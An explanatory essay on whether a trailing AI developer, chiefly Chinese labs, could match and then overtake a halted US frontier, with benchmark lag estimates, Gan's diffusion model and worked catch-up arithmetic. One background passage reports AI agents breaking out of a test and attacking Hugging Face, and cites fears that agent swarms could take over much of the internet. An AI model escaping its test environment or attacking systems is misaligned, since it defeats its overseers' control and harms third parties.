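# Matching a halted AI leader and advancing beyond it

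## Background: proposals to slow AI and the fear of being overtaken

In the second half of 2026, executives and staff at the largest AI companies asked for ways to slow the development of their own most capable systems. Most of those companies are American, and the most common objection is that Chinese companies would carry on, catch up within months and take the lead. Whether that would happen depends on what a *follower* (a developer or country behind the best) can do once the *leader* has stopped. The leader is whoever is at the *frontier*, the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Most of the argument is about Chinese labs, but the reasoning applies to any company or country in second place.

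### How developers build a frontier model

The systems in dispute are large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding agents. A model's abilities depend on its weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Training takes *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and power that a lab uses to train, test and run models. In testimony to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) described AI chips gathered by the hundreds of thousands, and soon by the millions. He named compute, energy and talent as the critical resources and said that China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

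Researchers begin by training small models to test ideas about a model's design, its data or the way it learns, and they discard most of those ideas. The rest go into one large run, called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and code. The model then learns by trial and error. It attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or software that must pass a test, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This method, called reinforcement learning, produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Other developers could copy the method only after someone had found that it worked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the frontier has since climbed 14 points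 a year on its capability index, against 6 points for models without that kind of reasoning.

After training a model, a developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface, as the leading US labs mostly do. It can also publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model, study it or train it further. Kimi K3 and the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, have such *open weights*. Developers who publish weights usually do not release the training data or the record of failed experiments that led to the recipe.

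A rival can learn from a model even when its weights are private. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which it can collect through the same interface that paying customers use. scaling01 uses the word more loosely, to include having a stronger model grade a weaker model's answers. Distillation is one channel of *diffusion*, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's know-how, results, staff or model outputs. Diffusion includes ordinary scientific exchange, as when a lab publishes a paper or an engineer changes jobs, as well as theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could erase much or all of the US lead overnight through distillation, stolen weights or copied research secrets.

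### The debate of 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer and blogger Willison later gave the count as 1,324. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competitive pressure kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks opponents of the statement were quick to ignore this distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the statement, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief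 executive, Dario Amodei.

The statement followed an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for going further than the letter had. The first was the attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater skill might be able to take over much of the internet. The second was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger,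 and that coordinated pacing would not make the United States lose its lead.

Several of his competitors agreed, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). President Donald Trump disagreed, telling reporters in Ireland a day after the essay appeared that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told them that a lab frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

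Commentators argued that the proposed slowdown would help China, as in Leavy's column *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Chinese state media, by contrast, described the proposal as an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

Amodei accepts much of the objection. In a sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted a slower pace, and set out principles for a law to achieve it. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

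### Halting, pacing and withholding

The words "pause" and "slowdown" cover three different acts in this debate, and a follower would face a different situation under each.

A *halt* means that the leader stops raising the capability of its models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants something close to this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on its behalf for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. During a halt, any progress the follower makes narrows the gap, because the leader's models are not improving.

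*Pacing* means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Parrack gives the example of capping the compute that labs may spend on research while they continue to sell their existing models. Amodei's sequel proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later models. Using their own forecasting model, Lifland and his co-workers estimate, with wide uncertainty, that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. They also found that if a lab postponed a pretraining run by six weeks while its research continued, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only two or three days, though they suspect this figure is a little low. The delay is so short because much of the progress comes from experiments, which would not stop.

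*Withholding* a release changes even less inside the lab. The developer finishes a model and keeps it from the public, for safety or commercial reasons, while its own staff may go on using it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI cancelled a release outright in September over safety concerns. Withholding denies a follower outputs it could have distilled, but the leader keeps advancing. A halt stops the leader's progress and leaves its existing models on sale, unless it withdraws them too. Someone who sees only the public models could easily mistake withholding for a halt, or a halt for withholding.

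How long a country can delay under any of these policies without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is. Supporters of a halt take this into account too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead would cover, so he wants an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to keep racing, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of: which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts.

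### How a lead becomes a number of months

Analysts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. One benchmark covers one kind of skill, and it stops being informative once every strong model gets nearly everything right, so they combine many. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. In the version that CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applied to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

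P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results at once, which puts every model on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* works on the same principle.

An analyst can convert a gap on the scale into months by finding when the leader had the follower's current score. The time since then is the *calendar lag*. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The calendar lag does not measure how much the leader has improved since then. On CAISI's scale, the best US model in the comparison had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

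The calendar lag also differs from the *catch-up time*, which is how long a follower would take to match the leader's best model if the leader halted today. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points on its index. At the frontier's pace since late 2024, 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The two figures differ presumably because the frontier rises in jumps, and the latest jumps were large. The analyst scaling01 similarly distinguishes a "backward-looking" gap from a "forward-looking" one. Using lines fitted to the index, scaling01 estimates that Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026, but would match Mythos Preview only about eleven months after its release. That projection extends a trend that Chinese labs set while US labs were ahead of them,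 so even the forward-looking figure does not describe a follower whose leader has halted.

The estimated gap can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of method. DeepSeek's V4 model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's own suite. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of university mathematics contest problems. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, deliberately or not, but they have much less chance to do so with tests they have never seen. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them for their results.

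Estimates of Kimi K3's lag varied similarly. scaling01 estimated that it trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index. Its weakness was clearer in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A follower can therefore match the leader in everyday coding and still be well behind in a skill that governments care about more.

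All these comparisons leave out models that the labs have not disclosed. A lag measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview would be about six weeks longer if it were measured from the day the lab's employees first had access. In July 2026, scaling01 thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their strongest models, making Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the lag should be corrected only by the difference between how long American and Chinese labs hold models back, which nobody outside the labs knows. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month. If the leader halted, the follower would have to match the leader's best internal model, which may be stronger than any model on sale.

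With those reservations, Chinese labs trail the US frontier by months rather than years. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. Such a lag measures the distance to a level that somebody has already reached by methods that are known to work and have partly leaked. Forecasts that China would overtake a halted United States often treat it as the time until China leads. But to lead, Chinese labs would have to advance past that level with no one ahead of them. Could they do that as quickly as they catch up, or is it a very different task?

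## Parity and advance: definitions and a simple model

Catching up with a halted leader and then moving ahead of it depend on different quantities, and a little algebra shows how much the two can differ. The algebra needs precise definitions, because people in this debate use "catch up", "overtake" and "take the lead" for several different events.

### Definitions

Suppose that one scale can rank all models, as the benchmark indexes attempt, and that the leader halts on a particular day. The *frozen level* is the level of the leader's best model on that day, released or not. Analysts can measure the calendar lag before a halt, but the *catch-up time* runs from the halt until the follower reaches the frozen level. *Parity* means that the follower's best model equals the frozen level across a broad set of tasks, and *overtaking* means that it exceeds that level across the same set by any amount.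 The *time to a margin* is the number of months from the halt until the follower is ahead by an amount that the forecaster stated in advance.

*Advance* means progress beyond the frozen level, and the margin is the amount of that progress. The natural unit is a month of the leader's former progress. A follower has a six-month margin when it has moved as far past the frozen level as the leader moved in its last six months before halting. At the frontier's recent pace, that is seven points on Epoch AI's index. The unit measures progress made rather than time taken, so a slow follower could need years to gain a six-month margin.

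If the follower's capability rises smoothly, it overtakes the halted leader an instant after reaching parity, which is probably why forecasters treat the two as one event. Gaining a lead of any size takes longer, and how much longer depends on how fast the follower can advance on its own.

### Hard cases

Real models are uneven, and they arrive one at a time, so it is worth trying the definitions on some awkward examples.

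A follower may lead on one benchmark and trail on most others. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* forecasts that a Chinese lab will pass the American frontier on a major leaderboard, but leaves open whether the lab could hold first place long enough to change the market's perception. Taking first place on a leaderboard might matter a great deal to investors, but it would be neither parity nor overtaking by the definitions above.

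Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between a narrow lead and parity. Moonshot AI published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. It also led a public ranking for building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or work with very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems not on Moonshot's list, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A count of wins is weak evidence of parity, because two equally capable models would each win on about half of a long list, and a model some months behind will still win on a few. A lead in one skill is still worth recording, especially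 if the skill is writing code for AI chips, which speeds up a lab's own experiments.

Equal capability at a lower price counts as parity, not an advance. A cheaper model lets the follower serve more customers or put more copies to work on research, which may speed up its later work, but the model can't do anything that the leader's couldn't. The distinction is less clear when a model's success depends on how much its user spends. The UK AI Security Institute lets models use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that they read and write) on its simulated hacking exercises, and the programming benchmark MirrorCode allows up to a billion. A model at a tenth of the price can make ten times as many attempts for the same money, so it may solve more tasks. A fair comparison fixes the budget for each task and reports the price separately. Kimi K3 may have been at a disadvantage on price, since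 scaling01 thinks it was larger than some of the American models it beat and reasoned less efficiently.

A halted leader's models can also become cheaper to run without becoming more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes, as its simplest pause, requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group expects human engineers to keep making the frozen models more efficient to run. Price cuts by the leader or the follower don't change the capability level at which the leader halted.

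If the leader's best models are unreleased, outsiders will announce parity too early. Only someone with access to the internal models can tell whether a rival has matched them. The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have that access so they can check that a company is keeping to its limits, but their tests would also measure the frozen level. Without those tests, a forecast needs one date for parity with the best public model and a later, less precise date for parity with the frozen level.

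A follower whose next model lands slightly above the frozen level meets the definition of overtaking but may still be unable to advance. If each new model adds four months' worth of progress, the first one past the frozen level will exceed it by up to four months' worth, and by two on average, simply because progress comes in steps. The model's designers may also have settled on its recipe while they still had a leader to learn from, and training a larger version of a copied recipe might yield one more step.

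The scores are also too imprecise to establish a narrow lead. From early results, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) and Mythos Preview's at 161 (158 to 166). The intervals touch, although the central estimates are nearly five months of frontier progress apart. Mythos Preview's interval is eight points wide, which is more than a six-month margin. A second and a third model that each went further than the last would be better evidence of an advance.

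### Gan's model of a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, describes how a follower would behave after a halt. The paper is mainly about how long an agreement between two rival powers to pause AI could last, which depends on how quickly one of them could catch up if the other stood still.

Capability in the model, written F for the leader and F_B for the follower, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering of machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. The story therefore starts at a milestone that members of the AI Futures Project expect, on their median estimates, between 2027 and 2030. From there the follower moves according to Gan's equation 7:

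dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. a_B is the speed of that research at the start, for a model at level 0. The exponential is the growth of the follower's research capacity as it acquires compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the speedup from using better models in research, and it rises tenfold between the two milestones.

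The remaining term is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. The "max" sets the term to zero once the follower has caught up, since it then has nothing left to learn from the leader.

After the leader halts, diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. Just before parity, the follower's progress comes almost entirely from its own research, so catching up takes longer than one would expect from the calendar lag. In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to reach parity. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

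The 81% comes from how Gan calibrated the model and is not a finding about Chinese labs. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which put the US lead at about four to eight months. The group estimated that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It gave no calculation for the year. Gan then chose a_B and δ so that the model would reproduce both numbers, and the 81% follows from that choice. The percentage therefore reflects the group's belief that China depends heavily on American work. Gan acknowledges this, calling the share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

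The diffusion share is also sensitive to its inputs. Assuming constant research speeds and a 12-month catch-up, Gan finds that the share is 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months, and 58% for eight months. So the AI Futures Project's own range covers both a follower that does only 6% of the work itself and one that does 42%.

The calibration implies that, at the same capability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's full speed. Under Gan's assumption about compute, a lab could reach that speed with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A leader could therefore cut capability research from half of its compute to about 0.9% without ever losing its place. If a real follower has much more than 1.7% of the leader's compute and uses it comparably well, the 12-month estimate is too long for a six-month lag.

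Gan also considers stronger followers, keeping the six-month lag. If the follower's own research runs at 0.27 of the leader's speed, which would take about 7% of the leader's compute, it reaches parity after 9.1 months. At 0.42 of the leader's speed, or about 18% of the compute, it reaches parity after 7.6 months. A follower with the leader's full compute and no diffusion takes 4.4 months. This is shorter than the lag because the follower makes the leader's last six months of progress with more compute than the leader had at the time.

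Compute also matters when both countries halt. If they keep acquiring chips, the capability gap stays the same, but a follower that later broke the agreement would have more compute for catching up. Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of such a pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Two followers at the same capability can therefore take very different amounts of time to reach the same frozen level.

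After parity, the follower has no leader to follow. Gan does not calculate how long it would take to build a given lead, but the published parameters are enough to work this out. After drawing level at month 12, the follower would need nearly 12 more months to make as much progress as the leader made in the six months before the halt, which is about half the leader's former pace. Progress would be far slower if the follower's research capacity were not doubling every year, and a real follower might not be able to sustain that growth.

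A temporary lead also doesn't guarantee reaching the top of the scale first. In one of Gan's runs, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes after a year and stays ahead until the leader restarts. The leader, having accumulated compute while it waited, then reaches the top first, at month 39.6.

### The same equation in growth economics

Economists have used equations of this form for decades. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that educated people adopt new techniques sooner, citing evidence from American farmers. In their second model, the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to the gap between it and the best technology known, and education makes it improve faster for a given gap. The users do no research of their own. If the best known technology stops improving,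 the gap shrinks towards zero but never closes, so a follower of this kind could never overtake the leader.

Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, applied the idea to countries and added domestic innovation, which makes overtaking possible. In their model, a country that trails in technology but has the better-educated workforce will pass the leader in finite time, because education also drives innovation at home. Even a little innovation is eventually enough to pass a leader that has halted, though how long that takes depends on the follower's own rate of innovation.

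Catching up may also get more expensive as it proceeds. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) assumes that copying is cheaper than innovating only over some range, and finds that rising copying costs slow followers down.

Economists disagree about the shape of the diffusion term. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared two versions using data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The version that fit better was one in which diffusion is weak both for countries very far behind and for those nearly level. The two versions are almost identical for a close follower, and in both, diffusion vanishes at parity. All this evidence concerns the productivity of whole countries over decades. It makes the form of Gan's equation more plausible for AI but does not provide any of the parameter values.

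### A simpler version

The following illustration assumes constant speeds to make the arithmetic easier to follow. It is not a forecast. Its formula for the catch-up time is Gan's constant-speed result in different symbols.

Measure capability in months of the leader's former progress, so that before the halt the leader moves at speed 1. The follower has trailed by a steady L months. Let r be its *own-research rate*, the speed at which it would progress with no leader to draw on, as a share of the leader's speed before the halt. With a gap of G, the follower moves at

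r + δG.

Before the halt the gap is L, and it stays at L only if the follower moves at speed 1 as well. So r + δL = 1, which gives

δ = (1 − r)/L.

When the leader halts, nothing widens the gap any longer, and it shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −r − δG.

Starting from L, the solution is

G(t) = (L + r/δ)·e^(−δt) − r/δ.

The follower reaches parity when G = 0, and that happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δL/r. Since δL = 1 − r, the right-hand side is simply 1/r. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

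months to parity = L · ln(1/r) / (1 − r).

From then on there is no diffusion, and the follower moves at speed r. A margin of m months of the leader's former progress takes it a further

m / r months.

For a lag of six months and a margin of six months, the formulas give these results:

| Own-research rate r | Share of progress from diffusion at the halt | Months from halt to parity | Further months to a six-month margin | Total months from halt |
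|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Close to 0% | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6.7 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8.3 | 12 | 20.3 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 12.1 | 30 | 42.1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 15.4 | 60 | 75.4 |
| 0.2, doubling every year | 80% | about 10 | about 12 | about 22 |

The follower in the top row is as good at research as the leader but started later. It passes the leader's frozen level without slowing down, so a forecast that it will match the leader in six months and be six months ahead in a year is correct. Forecasts that use the same speed for matching and advancing assume this kind of follower.

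With r at 0.2, the follower closes the first half of the gap in under four months and needs more than eight for the second half. Anyone who extrapolated from the first four months would expect parity before month eight, four months too early. Their estimate for the margin would be off by much more, since the follower takes three and a half years in total to reach it. Between the top row and r = 0.1, the time to parity rises by a factor of about two and a half, while the time from parity to the margin rises tenfold, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about r can still get the date of parity roughly right.

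In the last row, own research starts at 0.2 and doubles every year, as research capacity does in Gan's model. (The formula for parity becomes ln(1 + (γ + δ)L/r)/(γ + δ), where γ is the monthly growth rate of own research, about 0.058.) This growth brings parity forward by only two months but shortens the total by about 20. Growth in own research, whether from more compute or from AI that does research, therefore has most of its effect after parity.

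The same difference appears when the leader's government tries to slow the follower. With r = 0.2 again, halving diffusion at the moment of the halt, say by stopping distillation and theft, would delay parity by more than four months but would not slow the follower after parity. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter, say by denying it chips, would delay parity by less than two months but would add ten months to the time it then needs to gain a six-month margin.

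Unreleased models can delay a follower by much longer than the leader's head start. Suppose that the leader's best internal model is six weeks ahead of its best public one, and that followers learn only from what is public. Diffusion would then take a follower only to the public level, and it would have to make the last six weeks of progress alone. At r = 0.2, that takes 30 weeks. This is an upper estimate, because in practice some knowledge of internal models leaks through staff and theft.

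*Pacing* by the leader gives a different result from a halt. Gan shows that a leader which keeps moving at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses the lead, even if the gap shrinks. With r = 0.2 and a six-month lag, the lead of a leader that dropped to half speed would shrink towards 2.25 months of progress at its former speed and level off. But if the leader later had to halt completely, the follower would draw level in about seven months instead of 12.

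### Why a steady lag does not reveal the follower's own speed

Every follower in the table trailed the leader by six months and advanced at the same speed as the leader. For any r between 0 and 1, some value of δ produces this history. Even precise measurements of calendar lag therefore cannot distinguish these followers, although they behave very differently after parity.

Growth economists found the same problem with countries. In one version of the model in Benhabib and Spiegel's 2002 draft, countries that innovate at different rates on their own all end up growing at the rate of the leader, or "locomotive", each at its own constant distance behind. While the leader is advancing, a follower's growth rate therefore doesn't show whether the follower can innovate on its own.

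The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months and a year for the follower to catch up. Under Gan's constant-speed calculation, these estimates imply own-research rates between about 0.06 and 0.42. Followers at either rate would reach parity on the same day, but one at 0.42 would then need a little over 14 months to build a six-month margin, while one at 0.06 would need more than eight years.

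A shrinking lag is also limited evidence of a strong follower, because a follower that draws most of its progress from the leader can close a wide gap quickly and then stop closing it. With r = 0.2 and the same δ as in the table, a follower that began 12 months behind would approach a lag of six months and get no closer while the leader kept advancing. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted have Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never crossing on Epoch AI's index. Even if the first index is right and the lag is falling, it could level off in the same way, and extending the early trend to zero would then predict a crossing that never happens.

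In principle, a change in the leader's speed would be better evidence about r. If the leader doubled its pace, a follower with r = 1 and no diffusion would keep its old speed and fall steadily further behind. A follower with r = 0.2 would speed up, because a wider gap gives it more to learn from, and would settle less than seven months behind. The frontier did speed up after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and Chinese labs stayed within months of it. That fits a low r, but it is weak evidence, because more compute or better staff could have accelerated the follower's own research over the same period and produced the same lag.

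The remaining approach is to measure directly how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. The August 2026 essay *America First* points out that even if Chinese labs depend on American models to keep up, they could not necessarily take over once those models stopped improving. Its author would like a regular statistic for the proportion of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. That proportion would approximate 1 − r. The essay gives only one researcher's rough estimates, and its author does not know how confident the researcher is in them.

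## What a follower gains from having someone ahead

Gan's model and the simpler version both use one number, δ, for everything a follower gets from the leader, and in both, δ has no effect once the follower catches up. In practice, the help comes through at least six channels: proof that something can be done, hints about the method, published papers and code, staff who change employers, model outputs to train on, and theft. A halt would not close all of these channels at once, and some might still help a follower that had caught up.

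Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Many Chinese labs are in roughly that position. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks only inventing offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, though copying may put a lab in a better position to try.

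### Proof that it can be done

A lab has more ideas than it can test at full size. When a competitor shows that one of them works, the lab knows where to put its people and chips. OpenAI had no such assurance when it built o1, the first reasoning model. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the team believed in the general direction but that "the actual path to get here was never clear".

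OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Google followed in December with an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which a reviewer at Understanding AI found not quite as good. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. According to *How far behind are open models?*, R1 passed several of the benchmark thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass. Two days after R1's release, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) described a reasoning model from Moonshot AI.

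At least one of these followers seems to have needed much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

It is unclear from the dates how much the announcement itself helped, because some competitors may already have been working on the same idea. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, which would be very fast for a lab starting from nothing. OpenAI probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the followers were further behind than the release dates suggest.

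People in the industry often compare such episodes to the four-minute mile. In the popular story, runners believed nobody could run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in May 1954, and then others quickly followed. In some versions, 24 runners did it within a year.

Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) compares the story with the records, which contradict most of it. John Landy was the only other runner to break four minutes that season. Three more did so in 1955, all in the same race, and the total had reached ten after two and a half years. The mile record had not improved for nine years before Bannister, but records from the 800 metres to the 10,000 metres also stood still for much of that time, then fell quickly in the 1950s. The more likely causes of the stall are the Second World War, which stopped most athletes from competing, and a ban on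 the two Swedes who had been trading the mile record. One of them, Gunder Hägg, was also the first man to run 5,000 metres in under 14 minutes, and nobody improved on his time for 12 years.

The 1,500 metres is a good test because it is nearly a mile but has no famous barrier. If only nerves had been holding the milers back, some of them should have run 1,500-metre times equivalent to a sub-four-minute mile before 1954, but none did until after Bannister's race.

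Landy is the best evidence for the legend. According to National Review, he compared the last two seconds to a brick wall 21 weeks before Bannister's run, then ran 3:57.9 the month after it. Bannister thought the barrier had become psychological. Landy may well have been a case of the effect, but he is only one runner, and the pattern across the other distances fits the more ordinary explanation better.

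The argument about AI doesn't depend on the story of the four-minute mile. Milers in 1954 already knew what they had to do, and the old record was less than two seconds over the target. A lab that hears of a rival's success, by contrast, learns which of several expensive directions is worth funding. If the leader halts, a follower can still use that knowledge for every level the leader is known to have reached. Beyond those levels, it has no earlier success to rely on.

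### Hints, papers and code

A hint about the method leaves a follower fewer designs to try. AlphaFold 2 is an unusually clear case because the followers wrote down what they had been told. This system, from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, and DeepMind described it there only in outline.

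Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind had disclosed. Two of these were a network that passed information back and forth between a track for the sequence and a track for the distances between its parts, and training that adjusted every layer together, from the input sequence to the final coordinates. The team had no published method to copy, so it tried many ways of combining the five features. It built a two-track network, then improved the predictions by adding a third track for the coordinates, which was its own idea.

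The resulting system, RoseTTAFold, was published within seven months of DeepMind's system and on the same day as the full AlphaFold 2 paper. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, averaging 80.3% on the contest proteins against 90.2%, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart. It took about half the compute to train. Baek and colleagues thought the shortfall in accuracy might be due to their hardware, which limited the size of the networks they could explore.

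This follower was also very strong, a team from the laboratory that had come second in the contest. With five hints and a good idea of its own, the team got most of the way to the level DeepMind would have stayed at had it halted, but did not reach it. The team could not have learned from DeepMind's hints how to go beyond that level, because DeepMind had only described how it reached its own result.

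A full paper or working code saves a follower more work than a hint does, but copying still takes time. Epoch AI points out that a lab that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's model would need perhaps three months for the training run alone. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the need for research. Some of those experiments may be original work and others may be attempts to reconstruct methods that the leaders only half described, but the compute figures don't separate the two.

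Papers also help the leaders. DeepSeek published its MLA and GRPO techniques, which make models cheaper to run and train, and American labs can read about them. According to an economics paper that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on the same technology raise their research spending by 10%. That effect is substantial, but Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

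If the leader halted, its published work would stay available, including ideas that nobody had yet tried at scale. Universities and other followers would presumably keep publishing, so a follower that had overtaken the leader could still learn from published research, though less new work would appear. The new work would no longer include reports from someone who had already built the next model.

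### Staff who change employer

Researchers carry knowledge that papers leave out, especially about which experiments failed. They move both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for the French company Mistral, while many academics move to labs with more compute. The leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The large majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

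A halt could change this. People who joined a lab to build the next frontier model would have to do something else or move to a lab that was still building one. Nobody knows how many would leave. The halted labs would still have income from their existing models and could pay staff to work on safety or efficiency. More than a thousand employees had signed a statement in favour of being able to slow down, and they may be less likely than others to leave for a lab that won't. Governments could also restrict who works for whom.

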